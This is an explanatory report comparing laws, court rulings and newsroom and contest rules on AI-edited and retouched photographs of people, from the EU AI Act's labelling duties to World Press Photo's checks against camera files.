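The guidelines are stricter about products than about faces. One of the Commission's examples of a deep fake is an AI-generated advertising image that makes a product look more appealing than it is. In an advertisement for face cream, an AI-improved jar could need a label, while the model's AI-improved skin could pass as a cosmetic adjustment. The change to the skin would be harder to justify as cosmetic if the advertiser presented the skin as proof that the cream works.

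If a European university hung a banner like Stanford's, replacing one student would require a mark from the provider and a label from the university. Slimming the other two would also require a mark, but the university could argue that this was a cosmetic adjustment and needed no label. The argument is weak when the picture shows real students whom other people on campus know, but paragraph 116 does not rule it out. If the university did label the banner, it would meet its duty under Article 50(4), even though the replaced student would still be missing from the photograph.

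### Who is left out

The largest group outside the labelling rule is private users. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that this group includes people who make deep fakes in a personal capacity and post them on social media. The exclusion ends when someone regularly earns money from the activity or otherwise acts in the course of a business, trade, occupation or freelance work. So an account that posts altered paparazzi shots of celebrities may have to label them if the posts bring in steady income, but a fan who posts one once for fun doesn't.

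A private user's exemption from labelling doesn't extend to the provider. The European Commission gives the example of a family that puts deep fakes on its Christmas card. The family doesn't have to label them, but the company that supplied the tool must mark them. A school pupil who edits a pig's snout onto a classmate's face wouldn't have to label the picture either, and it probably isn't a deep fake.

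Online platforms that only carry other people's pictures aren't deployers, though the Commission strongly encourages them to keep marks and labels intact. A company that orders an advertisement from an agency isn't a deployer either if it lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI. Deployers outside the EU must comply if they foresee that people in the EU will see the result, and posting a deep fake on the open internet can be enough to bring them under the rules.

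Article 50 does not cover edits made without AI, so it could apply to the picture of Donald Trump with Xi Jinping only if the editor used AI to insert the aide.

### Dates, adoption and fines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. A late amendment to the Act gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, but it gave deployers no extra time to add labels. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Modulos' *The AI Act Omnibus Is Now Law* (2026). The December deadline has passed, so the marking rule now covers both old and new editors. Nobody has to mark or label pictures made before 2 August.

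On 20 July the European Commission approved the content of its draft guidelines on Article 50 but did not formally adopt them. The cover note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), states that adoption will follow once all the language versions are ready and that the guidelines will apply only from then. Article 50 therefore took effect in August while the guidance on it was still formally a draft.

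The European Commission's download page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The Commission last updated the page on 5 November 2026, which is consistent with formal adoption around then but doesn't confirm it, since the only publication date on the page is still 20 July. The page mentions no change to the July wording.

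National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for some systems, including editing tools built on a general-purpose model from the same supplier. Providers and deployers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice on marking and labelling content. Those who don't sign it must show compliance another way and can expect more requests for information.

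The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a portrait studio with a turnover of €400,000 would risk at most €12,000 for an unlabelled deep fake.

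## Other legal tests for altered photographs of people

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers the disclosure of AI edits to pictures but doesn't forbid any edits. Other laws protect narrower interests, such as a person's sexual privacy, a voter's judgment or a border officer's ability to match a face. Some ban the altered picture outright, and an edit that one law doesn't cover can be an offence under another.

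### Intimate images

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. The Act also covers faked images, using the term "digital forgery". A digital forgery is an intimate picture of an identifiable person that someone made with software, "including by adapting, modifying, manipulating, or altering an authentic visual depiction". A reasonable person viewing the picture as a whole must also find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual".

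The definition has no exception for minor edits and hardly needs one, because the Act also applies to genuine photos. Brightening a genuine intimate photo before posting it therefore makes no difference. Cropping out the face may not take a photo outside the Act either, because a distinguishing feature such as a unique birthmark is enough to make a person identifiable, according to the Congressional Research Service.

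Willkie's *Congress Passes TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that, for adults, the law also requires that the image not be a matter of public concern and that the publisher intend or cause harm. For minors, it is enough that the publisher wants to humiliate or harass the child, or to arouse anyone.

"Indistinguishable" is a strict standard. A fake too crude to meet it may still humiliate the person depicted. Someone might also argue that the words "made with AI" across the picture make it distinguishable when viewed as a whole. The wording allows that argument, although the result would be perverse because the notice does not help the person depicted.

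Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the person depicted is a minor. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that these criminal provisions took effect immediately. Online platforms had up to a year to prepare for a separate duty to remove reported images within 48 hours, which has applied since May 2026. The Act does not expressly give victims a right to sue. An older federal law lets people sue over genuine intimate images, but whether it covers digital forgeries is unsettled, according to NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*.

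The EU restricts the tools instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also delayed the marking rule, bans AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* traces the ban to the scandal over the chatbot Grok undressing people in photographs, and gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for existing products. It describes a ban on tools whose primary purpose is to undress people, but the final text also covers a general editor if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

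The ban has an unusually clear exception for retouching. Editing an existing intimate picture doesn't count as manipulation if the edit "does not increase the exposure of any depicted intimate parts" or change the nature of any sexual activity shown. The regulation's examples are changing the background, adding a text heading and enhancing contrast or brightness. A tool can apply this test by comparing the original picture with the edited one, without information about the caption or the audience.

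The viewer standard is also firmer than the American one. The image must show the face or body in a credible, lifelike way, but the body needn't match the person's real one and the setting can be absurd. A notice that AI made the picture wouldn't exempt it from the ban.

Neither law covers every edit that sexualises someone. The EU's list of intimate parts includes exposed buttocks, which aren't in Willkie's summary of the American definition. Replacing a colleague's office clothes with a bikini is plainly a material alteration, but it falls outside both laws if no intimate parts show. And because the AI Act doesn't count private individuals as deployers, its ban on use probably doesn't cover a teenager who uses a tool at home to undress a classmate in a photo. Other criminal laws may apply, and the tool's provider remains responsible for its safeguards.

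### A person's likeness

U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced on 20 May, would give everyone in the United States a property right in realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance. It defines a "digital replica" as a newly created, highly realistic representation of an identifiable person. The definition covers pictures in which the person never appeared, but it covers altered versions of real pictures only if "the fundamental character of the performance or appearance has been materially altered". This report's dividing line uses almost the same term.

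"Appearance" here could mean how someone looks, in which case making a person much thinner might qualify. It could also mean the fact of appearing in a picture, as in "a guest appearance", and the word "performance" beside it makes this reading more natural. Slimming someone then usually wouldn't qualify, but moving them from a dinner to a riot would. Under either reading, the "fundamental character" test is harder to meet than the EU's rule on marks, which applies to any change of body shape.

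The altered celebrity photographs from autumn 2026 differ in how clearly they fit the definition. The picture that put Miley Cyrus's face on Lena Dunham's body fits easily, because Cyrus was never in the original. The definition might also cover the version of Cyrus's own photograph that made her look unhealthily thin, depending on what "appearance" means. The Billie Eilish cigarette photograph is harder still to classify, because only the object in her hand changed.

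The bill exempts satire, commentary, some uses in news reports and documentaries, and uses that are "fleeting or negligible". It would hardly have helped the students on Stanford's banner. Billy Ramirez would have no claim, because the banner contains no replica of him. The two students whom the editor made thinner might have a claim. However, anyone other than an online service can avoid liability by removing the picture promptly after learning that it breaks the rules, and Stanford took its banners down.

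Companies that offer general-purpose editors would mostly be safe too, because the bill targets products that are primarily designed or marketed to copy specific people without permission, or that have little other commercial use. Critics still find the definition of a replica too broad. ITIF's *The NO FAKES Act Needs Changes to Protect Video Games* (2026) warns that the definition would cover a player who makes a character resembling a real person in *The Sims*, a life-simulation game.

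None of this is law yet. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill in June, replacing its text with an amended version. Piracy Monitor's *US bi-partisan support for AI deepfakes bill to protect intellectual property rights* still quotes the "materially altered" wording when reporting the vote. In August, Byte Back (2026) still treated the bill's passage as uncertain. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

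### Elections

California's AB 2839, which took effect on 17 September 2024, has one of the clearest statutory descriptions of retouching. *California AB 2839 (Election Advertisements)* (2024), AGORA's archive copy, defines "materially deceptive content" as media that someone intentionally created or modified by digital means so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". It excludes minor modifications that don't "significantly change the perceived contents or meaning of the content", such as changing the brightness or contrast of images or removing background noise from audio.

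That definition combines an effect test with a content test, and it would classify many ordinary edits sensibly. The prohibition was much narrower than the definition. For candidates, it applied only in the 120 days before an election. The content had to show them doing or saying something they hadn't done or said, and it had to be reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances. The person distributing it also had to know it was false or be reckless about the truth. Taking ten years off a candidate's face would probably have been lawful even if it misled voters, because it doesn't show the candidate doing or saying anything they hadn't done or said.

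Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued on the day the governor signed the law. About two weeks later, on 2 October 2024, federal judge John Mendez suspended the law with a preliminary injunction. He gave his final ruling on 29 August 2025 in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

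Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But the law restricted political speech because of its content, so the state had to show that it had chosen the least restrictive means, and it failed. The judge pointed to fact-checking, replies from other speakers and existing defamation law as alternatives. He also found viewpoint discrimination, since the law punished false pictures that harmed a candidate but not flattering ones.

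Judge Mendez separately held that the law was too vague. He criticized phrases such as "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate", because the same picture might please one voter and repel another. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris video broke the law, the lawyer took no position. Satirists could avoid liability by adding a notice at least as large as any other text, but Mendez wrote that a compulsory notice would "kill the joke".

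The court's reasoning did not depend on the exclusion for brightness and contrast, so the exclusion's wording is still a useful model. An American legislature that penalises political pictures for being misleading will face the same objections, but the First Amendment doesn't stop a newspaper or a software company from adopting the same wording as its own policy.

The final order bars California from enforcing AB 2839 only against the named plaintiffs, so the law remains on the books but has little chance of surviving another challenge. The state appealed in the wider case, but Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) lists only issues about AB 2655, a companion law for online platforms. In 2025 legislators considered a bill, AB 502, to narrow AB 2839. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502 (Pellerin)*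 (2025) says the bill would have exempted satire that a reasonable person would recognise and given the right to sue to the people depicted instead of anyone who saw the content.

### General labelling rules in India, China and California

India's rules on synthetic media took effect on 20 February 2026. Mondaq's *India's New Deepfake Regulation* quotes the definition, which covers material that someone created or altered with a computer, that appears real, and that viewers are likely to perceive "as indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". Like the American law on intimate images, the Indian definition depends mainly on the word "indistinguishable", but it applies to every kind of picture.

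India's 2026 IT rules exclude routine edits such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression, as long as they don't materially alter the substance or context of the original. They also exclude improvements to accessibility and clarity. Mondaq's *India's 2026 IT Rules on Synthetic Media* adds that the exclusions apply only to someone who acts in good faith and doesn't mean to create a false or misleading record.

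Good faith is an awkward test for AI editors, because an accidental change like the one to Rhiannon Morgan's skin can be material even if nobody meant harm. The exclusion for routine editing wouldn't necessarily cover such a picture. The exclusion for clarity has the same weakness as the EU's exemption for sharpening, since it could cover an invented face. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* reports that the rules require labels on pictures within the definition and give platforms three hours to take down illegal content.

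China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025. They require a hidden label in the file's metadata for AI-generated content, and a visible label for services that could confuse or mislead the public. For pictures of people, the visible label depends on a list in China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis". The list includes face generation, face replacement, the manipulation of faces or posture, and editing that significantly changes someone's identifying characteristics. That is closer than any other labelling rule here to a test of whether the picture still shows the same person. Unlike the EU's labelling rule, the measures also require ordinary users to declare AI-generated content when they post it.

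California's AI Transparency Act is closer to a pure process test. It covers providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and an October 2025 amendment moved its start date to 2 August 2026. Providers must offer a free tool that detects their system's output, put a hidden disclosure in what the system creates, and let users add a visible disclosure to any image the system "created or altered". Nobody has to decide whether an alteration was material, but the user chooses whether to add the visible disclosure and may be the person trying to mislead viewers.

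### Retouched bodies in advertising

Norway and France regulate a kind of edit that the European Commission's guidelines treat leniently as "cosmetic adjustments". Both countries specify which altered features require a label, whether or not the retoucher used AI.

Since 1 July 2022, Norway has required a standard label on advertisements that alter a person's body shape, size or skin through retouching or other manipulation. Both the advertiser and whoever made the advertisement, including influencers, must comply. Since 1 October 2017, France has required commercial photographs of models to carry the words "photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) if software has made the model's figure slimmer or fuller. The fine is €37,500 and can rise to 30 per cent of what the advertiser spent on the advertisement. A 2023 law on influencers extended the labelling requirement to changes in the appearance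 of the face.

Smoothing a model's skin can therefore require a label in Norway but not in France. Neither country's rule depends on whether viewers were deceived, so an advertiser can't defend a slimmed waist by saying that everyone knows models are retouched. This makes the rules quick to apply and fits their purpose of reducing the pressure that idealised bodies put on viewers.

The evidence that labels achieve this is poor. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers found that labels on media images did not reliably protect viewers' body image. A viewer who knows that a waist has been altered can still compare her own with it. *Directing gaze*, an eye-tracking study by Bury, Tiggemann and Slater (2014), even found that labels naming the retouched body parts led women to look at those parts.

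Labels may inform people even if they don't make them feel better, and an advertiser who dislikes the label can avoid it by not altering the body in the photo. But these studies are a reason not to rely on a notice to undo a picture's effect on viewers.

### Passport photographs

Passport offices have the strictest and simplest rule. The UK requires a digital photo to be "unaltered by computer software", and the US State Department tells applicants not to change their photos with software, phone apps, filters or AI. Neither makes an exception for improvements that leave the person recognisable. Taken literally, the British rule therefore forbids removing red-eye, which the EU exempts from marking.

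These rules are strict because the photo's only purpose is to let a border officer or a face-recognition system match it with a living face. A scar that a portrait studio would hide helps with that match. Changes too small for a person to notice may also affect the system's match score. In a type of fraud called morphing, someone blends two people's faces into one portrait so that both can travel on the same passport. Germany responded in May 2025 by requiring photos for identity documents to come from the issuing office or directly from a photographer over a secure connection.

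Taken literally, though, "unaltered" excludes every phone photograph, because the phone's software processes each picture before anyone sees it. The rule only makes sense if it refers to changes made after capture. But then it would not cover a phone that smooths skin by default, as new iPhones did in 2018, even though a forbidden filter has the same effect on the face.

### Enhanced pictures as evidence

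In *State of Washington v. Puloka* (2024), the defendant faced murder charges over a shooting outside a bar. His lawyers wanted to show the jury a bystander's phone video that an expert had sharpened with an AI program. Judge Leroy McCullough of King County Superior Court refused to allow it on 29 March 2024.

Washington's courts admit new scientific methods only if the relevant experts generally accept them, and McCullough found that forensic video analysts didn't accept this one. He wrote that the program used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". He was also concerned that the enhanced copy could confuse the jury and lead to a separate trial about how the software worked. The ruling did not exclude the original recording.

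One trial court made this decision about one program, so other judges needn't follow it, but the reasoning also applies to still photographs. The court couldn't check how the model generated the new pixels, and that was enough to make the video unusable. The defence didn't have to be dishonest, and nobody had to identify a specific false detail. By contrast, an expert who brightens a picture can state the exact operation and let the other side repeat it.

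In federal court, a picture satisfies Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence if there is enough evidence for a jury to find that it is "what the proponent claims it is". A proposed Rule 707 would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. The public could comment on the proposal until February 2026, and if adopted, it can't take effect before December 2027 under the usual timetable for federal rules. The rules committee has also drafted a rule on suspected deepfakes, but kept it in reserve when it published Rule 707.

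### Defamation and changes of meaning

In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that deliberately altering a quotation counts as a knowing falsehood only if the alteration "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had accused the journalist Janet Malcolm of attributing to him things he had not said. The Court rejected his argument that any alteration beyond correcting grammar should count.

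The Court then compared the published quotations with tapes of the interviews. One quotation had Masson saying he changed his middle name because "it sounded better". On the tape he said he "just liked" it, and the Court found no material difference. Another quotation had him calling himself an "intellectual gigolo", a phrase that wasn't on the tapes, and the Court said a jury could find that this changed the meaning.

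The method carries over to photographs quite well. Like quotation marks, a photograph leads people to expect a record rather than somebody's summary. In both cases, the altered version is compared with an original, and minor tidying is harmless. The Court also recognised that a false quotation can injure someone through the manner of speaking it attributes to them, whatever facts it states. Adding a sneer or a cigarette to a photograph could injure the person shown in the same way.

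There are two difficulties. First, a sentence has a fairly definite meaning on its own, while a picture of a man with his eyes closed could show grief, boredom or a blink, depending on the caption. Second, the Court's tolerance rested partly on the practical problems of turning speech into print, whereas someone who edits a photograph starts with an exact record and has less excuse for departing from it.

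In *Hoffman v. Capital Cities/ABC* (2001), an appeals court ruled on the actor Dustin Hoffman's claim over the use of his likeness in an altered photograph. *Los Angeles Magazine* had taken a still from the film *Tootsie*, kept Hoffman's head, and replaced his body with that of a model in a new dress. Hoffman lost because he hadn't shown that the magazine intended readers to believe they were seeing his own body. The court judged that intent partly from the article, which had described the pictures as digital alterations of famous film stills, and the size of the change did not decide the case.

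*Masson* is also narrower than a general rule against fabrication. It concerns public figures, who must prove that the publisher knew of the falsehood or was reckless about it. The altered picture must also damage their reputation. Adding a smile to a politician's face, for example, may completely change the photograph's meaning without defaming anyone.

### One edit, different answers

In the table, "viewer standard" means whose impression of the picture counts, if anyone's.

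| Law or case | Trigger | Exclusion | Viewer standard | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Publishing an intimate forgery | Matters of public concern, for adults | Reasonable person can't distinguish it from a real picture | Prison; removal within 48 hours |
| EU ban on nudification tools | Realistic intimate image without explicit consent | Edits that don't increase exposure | Credible, real-life depiction | Tool or use banned; fines |
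| NO FAKES (bill, as introduced) | Replica, or "materially altered" appearance | Satire, some news uses, negligible uses | Highly realistic and readily identifiable | Civil lawsuit |
| AB 2839 (California; court found it unconstitutional) | Deceptive election content likely to do harm | Minor changes, such as brightness | Reasonable person | Injunction or damages |
| India's 2026 rules | Altered picture that appears real | Routine or good-faith editing | Likely to seem indistinguishable from reality | Label |
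| China's labelling measures | AI generation; significant change to identity | No visible label if confusion is unlikely | Public confusion | Visible or hidden label |
| AI Transparency Act (California) | Output of a large provider's AI system | Smaller providers | None | Hidden disclosure; optional visible one |
| Norway | Body shape, size or skin changed in an advertisement | Other features | None | Label |
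| France (2017 rule) | Model made slimmer or fuller | Other features | None | Label; fine for omitting it |
| UK and US passports | Any software alteration | None | None | Rejected photograph |
| *Puloka* | AI enhancement that experts don't accept | None stated | Risk of confusing the jury | Enhanced copy excluded |
| *Masson* | Material change in meaning that harms reputation | Changes that leave the meaning intact | Effect on the reader | Damages |

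Brightening a face disqualifies a passport photo, but it is the edit that the laws most often list as harmless. AB 2839 and the EU's ban on nudification tools both make an exception for brightness, and India's rules exempt colour adjustment, a similar edit.

The tests disagree more about sharpening. The EU's guidelines exempt it from marking and India's rules exclude improvements to clarity, but the court in *Puloka* rejected AI sharpening because it can add invented detail. The exemptions are defensible for a holiday picture, as is the court's position for a murder trial.

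A photo with a slimmed waist needs a label in a Norwegian or French advertisement and a mark under the EU's guidelines. It probably isn't a digital replica under the NO FAKES bill, and AB 2839 wouldn't have covered it unless it also showed a candidate doing something they hadn't done. In defamation law, the outcome would depend on whether the edit made people think worse of the person. The accounts that used an artificially thin Cyrus to tell a story about her divorce would face more legal risk than a fashion brand that made the same edit.

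The laws on intimate images and likeness give rights to people who appear in the altered picture, so they offer nothing to someone who has been removed from it altogether. Labelling rules may apply, but they protect viewers. The NO FAKES bill might have given Ramirez a claim if someone had added him to a banner without asking, but it gives him none for being replaced.

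## What news organisations and photo contests allow

A press photographer who clones a stranger out of a street scene usually breaks no law, but may lose their job. News agencies have set their own limits on editing since long before AI editors existed. In 1990, when the Associated Press (AP) was moving to digital processing, executive photo editor Vincent Alabiso told staff in a memo that AP did not alter photographs and that "pictures, like words, must always tell the truth". Nieman Reports reprinted the memo.

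### What the codes permit and forbid

The Associated Press (AP) sets out its current rules in *Telling the Story*. Photographers may crop a picture, convert it to grayscale, remove sensor dust and scratches, and make normal adjustments to tone and colour. They may also dodge and burn, which means lightening or darkening selected areas. All of these changes must be limited to what is "minimally necessary for clear and accurate reproduction". AP forbids other changes to the content, including some most people would consider harmless, such as blurring a background or removing red-eye.

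Barrett's *Standards around generative AI*, AP's guidance for its journalists, applies the agency's existing rule on altering photos to AI. AP doesn't alter any elements of its photos, so staff may not use generative AI to add or remove elements either.

The table compares AP with three other agencies and the National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), the American professional body. The AFP and Getty Images entries rely on The Conversation. The Reuters entry comes from *The use of Photoshop* (2015), a blog's copy of what appears to be the agency's guide, which Reuters may have revised since. The NPPA's rule comes from iMediaEthics' *NPPA Ethics Code leads the way in the Photoshop jungle*, and the reason for it comes from PetaPixel's *NPPA ‘Emphatically Opposes’ White House’s Manipulation of Journalistic Images* (2026).

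| Organisation | Allowed | Banned | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | Cropping, dodging and burning, grayscale, dust and scratch removal, normal toning | Other changes to content, blurred backgrounds, red-eye removal | Images must always be accurate |
| Reuters | Cropping, sizing, balancing tone and colour | Additions and deletions; excessive lightening, darkening, blurring or colour changes | These change the content, disguise parts of it or misrepresent the original light |
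| AFP | No list quoted | Staging, manipulation or editing that gives a false picture of events | Contained in the ban |
| Getty Images | Colour adjustment, removal of dust and red-eye | "Extreme" changes to colour or light | None quoted |
| NPPA | Editing that keeps the content and context intact | Manipulation that could mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects | Credibility, public trust and the historical record |

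*The Integrity of The Image*, a study by David Campbell that the World Press Photo contest commissioned in 2014, found that news organisations have much the same rules. They forbid adding or removing anything, with a general exception only for dust and scratches, and they accept limited toning. Some also blur faces or number plates when the law requires it or they judge it necessary. An altered picture can still run as an illustration if the caption or credit calls it a "photo-illustration" or something similar.

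AP has a similar exception for graphics. A designer may cut a politician's head out of a photograph and set it on a plain background beside a logo, but the result must not look like a photograph.

AFP and the NPPA prohibit edits that mislead viewers, while AP prohibits changing a picture's content even when the change is harmless. Under that rule, AP cut ties in January 2014 with Narciso Contreras, a freelancer who had shared a Pulitzer Prize, because he had cloned a colleague's video camera out of the corner of a picture from Syria. J-Source reported that some people objected that the edit hadn't changed the picture's meaning. They were probably right, and he might have had a defence under AFP's wording.

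AP's severity is easier to understand given that readers can't compare the published picture with the camera file. If AP promised to remove only unimportant things, readers would have to trust each photographer's idea of what is unimportant. AP applied the same sanction in 2004 to a photographer who had raised the water level in a picture, according to Nieman Reports' *Detecting the Truth in Photos*. That edit was plainly misleading, and AP didn't need a separate rule for it.

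The codes are weakest on toning. PhotoShelter (2015), a photo-hosting company's blog, complained that words such as "excessive" and "minor" imply worldwide agreement without showing where the limit is. Reuters tried to be more precise in its older rules, which Reviewed's *Reuters Issues New Photoshop Rules for Photographers* describes. They banned automatic brightness correction, sharpening inside the camera and the airbrush tool. Such a list is easy to follow but dates quickly. Phones now sharpen pictures by default, so the old ban would exclude most phone photographs from the news.

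None of these codes has an exception for improving someone's looks. The NPPA's ban on misrepresenting subjects comes closest to a rule protecting the person depicted, and a newsroom following it couldn't have published a photo of Rhiannon Morgan with her hands smoothed. AP also forbids its writers to alter quotations, even to correct grammar, which is a stricter standard than the US Supreme Court set in *Masson*.

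### Fashion, celebrity and advertising pictures

According to The Conversation, fashion and celebrity outlets have looser guidelines and often airbrush photos. PetaPixel's *The Ethics of Photo Editing* defends the difference on the grounds that pictures serve different purposes. Portrait photographers have always removed spots and softened wrinkles, and people expect it. An advertising photographer's job is to make the product look as good as possible, while a photojournalist presents a picture as showing what the scene looked like.

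In one of the article's examples, a member of a board of directors misses the group photograph, so the photographer takes that member's picture later and adds it. By the article's standard, the picture is legitimate if the caption reads "the board of directors", but it would be a lie if the caption stated that all of them attended the meeting.

The example works for a company brochure, but AP would reject the picture under either caption. Pictures also move between these settings. A magazine's retouched portrait of an actor can become a news picture if the actor dies or goes to court, and news readers won't expect retouching the way fashion readers do.

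### World Press Photo and AI tools

World Press Photo, an annual contest for photojournalism and documentary photography, has published much more detailed rules than the agencies, but for the same reason. Its *Why manipulation matters* explains that audiences should be able to trust the winning pictures as accurate records of what the photographer witnessed.

World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation* bars entrants to the 2026 contest from adding, rearranging, reversing, distorting or removing people or objects. Its examples come from earlier contests, in which entrants had removed marks on a body, small objects, shadows and spots of reflected light, and had enlarged bodies or costumes. The same rules apply to portraits, so a photographer can't remove a scar or add one.

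For AI tools, the organisers sort by what the tool does to the information in the picture:

- **Generative fill** leads to automatic disqualification, as do wholly generated images.
- **AI enlargers** also break the rules. The contest names Adobe Super Resolution and Topaz Photo AI, because they introduce new information to enlarge and sharpen a picture.
- **Denoise**, automatic adjustments of levels, colour and contrast, and automatic selection of an object for local adjustment are acceptable up to a point. The organisers and the jury decide where that point is.

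In the 2024 World Press Photo contest, the jury excluded two entries for significant use of Denoise, a restricted tool that removes speckle. According to World Press Photo's *Technical Report 2024 Contest* (2024), the tool adds new information at its maximum setting. The same tool can therefore produce an acceptable or an unacceptable picture depending on its setting, and a rule that only named permitted tools would not account for this.

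World Press Photo's *2026 Contest Judging Procedures* also requires entrants using phones to shoot in standard mode, and rules out pictures taken in HDR, portrait or panorama mode. The contest accepts only single exposures, although many phones merge several frames even in standard mode. In practice, the contest accepts a phone's default processing but bans extra processing that the photographer chooses.

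World Press Photo opened its 2027 contest for entries on 1 December 2026. Its *Frequently asked questions* confirms that generative fill and fully generated images are still prohibited.

### Checking an entry against the camera file

Since 2014 World Press Photo has required camera files from photographers whose entries reach the later rounds of its contest. Its *Verification process* lists what they can send, and one raw file is enough. A photographer who has only JPEGs must supply at least seven consecutive frames, including three from before the entry and three from after it. The same applies to phone pictures, which the photographer must email directly from the phone. Film photographers send unprocessed scans with a contact sheet. Anyone who can't provide the files is eliminated.

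The organisers don't explain why they ask for seven frames, but it is probably because faking a series is much harder than faking one picture. If someone had removed a bystander from a JPEG before submitting it as an original, the bystander would probably still appear in the neighbouring frames.

Two independent analysts then compare each entry with its original. World Press Photo's *How is manipulation detected?* describes the steps:

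1. They load both pictures into Photoshop as separate layers, then resize and align them.
2. They switch back and forth between the layers and look for differences.
3. They use blending modes, which combine the layers mathematically, to make the differences stand out. Subtracting one layer from the other, for example, leaves black wherever the two match.
4. They compare the histograms, which count how many pixels have each brightness. A large pile of pixels at pure black suggests that darkening has destroyed detail.
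5. They examine the pictures at full size, one picture pixel to one screen pixel.

If the analysts find that someone added or removed content, the organisers exclude the entry and any others from that photographer. If the problem is toning, the jury debates and decides whether the change was significant. In 2016, excluding an entry for toning required votes from five of the seven jurors.

That division of labour is sensible, since a vanished shadow leaves much less to argue about than a corner that may be too dark.

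### How many entries fail

The newest figures below come from 2024. The older ones are from World Press Photo's *The 2016 Photo Contest* (2016), and the percentages are shares of the entries that analysts examined.

| Contest | Entries examined | Out for adding or removing content | Out for toning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100 | 12 (12%) | 8 (8%) | 20% |
| 2016 | 174 | 7 (4%) | 22 (13%) | 17% |
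| 2024 | 141 | 9 (6%) | 29 (21%) | 27% |

The rows are not fully comparable. In 2024 the contest requested files for 380 entries, but the analysts reviewed 141. If the other 239 were all sound, the failure rate would be 10 per cent. For 2015, Amateur Photographer reported at the time that the organisers had requested files for 92 entries, not 100. The 2016 report mentions four entries with excessive changes of hue, but it isn't clear whether these are among the 22.

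Even so, about a sixth to a quarter of the entries that analysts examined failed. The photographers were experienced professionals who knew the rules and knew they might have to hand over their files.

Few of these photographers seem to have been trying to fool anyone. The 2016 report describes the removed objects as very small and accepts that the photographers didn't intend to mislead the jury about the picture's meaning. Lars Boering, then the contest's managing director, said in TIME's *World Press Photo Finds Fewer Manipulated Entries in This Year’s Photojournalism Contest* that "we received a lot of apologies". Several photographers said they had sent the wrong file. By the definitions used here, many of those entries contained retouching, but the contest's rule treated it as a material alteration. The organisers accept that the rule covers some harmless edits because they would otherwise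 have to argue about whether each missing object, such as a cigarette end, changed the picture's meaning.

Before the 2016 contest, the organisers also published videos with examples of forbidden edits. The share of entries that failed for adding or removing content then fell from 12 to 4 per cent, although several entrants still removed almost exactly the kind of thing the videos had shown as forbidden. The share that failed for toning rose. Examples may deter photographers from removing objects more than from darkening corners, but the organisers also sensed that juries were becoming stricter about colour, and two contests are too few to separate the explanations.

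### The Princess of Wales's family photograph

On 10 March 2024, Kensington Palace released a photograph of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children. It was the first official picture of her since her abdominal surgery in January, and people had been speculating about her health for weeks. Within hours, AP, Reuters, AFP and Getty had told their clients to stop using it. Agencies call this a "kill order", according to The Conversation.

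AP pointed to Princess Charlotte's left hand, which did not line up with the sleeve of her cardigan. Catherine apologised the next day and said that, like many amateur photographers, she occasionally experimented with editing. The palace did not release the unedited photograph, so the full list of changes has never become public.

The misaligned cuff doesn't mislead viewers about the family. If it had been the only change, this report would class it as clumsy retouching. The agencies still had two good reasons to withdraw the picture. Their codes apply whether or not a change matters and, more importantly, they couldn't find out whether the editing had changed anything that mattered. The cuff showed that somebody had edited the picture, but without the original, a news editor couldn't tell whether the rest came from one moment or several, or whether someone had altered Catherine's face.

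That uncertainty was worse because many people were treating the photograph as evidence of how Catherine was doing. The same edits on a private Christmas card would have bothered nobody. As The Conversation points out, the withdrawal meant only that the picture fell short of the agencies' standards, not that it was fake or AI-generated. Much of the public took it to mean something worse. That is a drawback of a strict rule, since agencies issue the same kill order for a tidied sleeve as for an invented person.

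### The White House's arrest photograph

On 22 January 2026 the White House posted an altered photograph of a protester whom federal agents had arrested in Minneapolis. *Follow-Up* (Schonauer, 2026) identifies her as Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer. In the White House version she is sobbing, and her skin looks darker.

The alteration was easy to establish because Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, had posted the unaltered photograph earlier the same day. Levy Armstrong looks composed in Noem's version, but the two pictures otherwise show the same moment, with the same agent beside her. Anyone could compare them, roughly as the World Press Photo analysts do. If Noem had not posted first, the case would have depended on detection software or witnesses.

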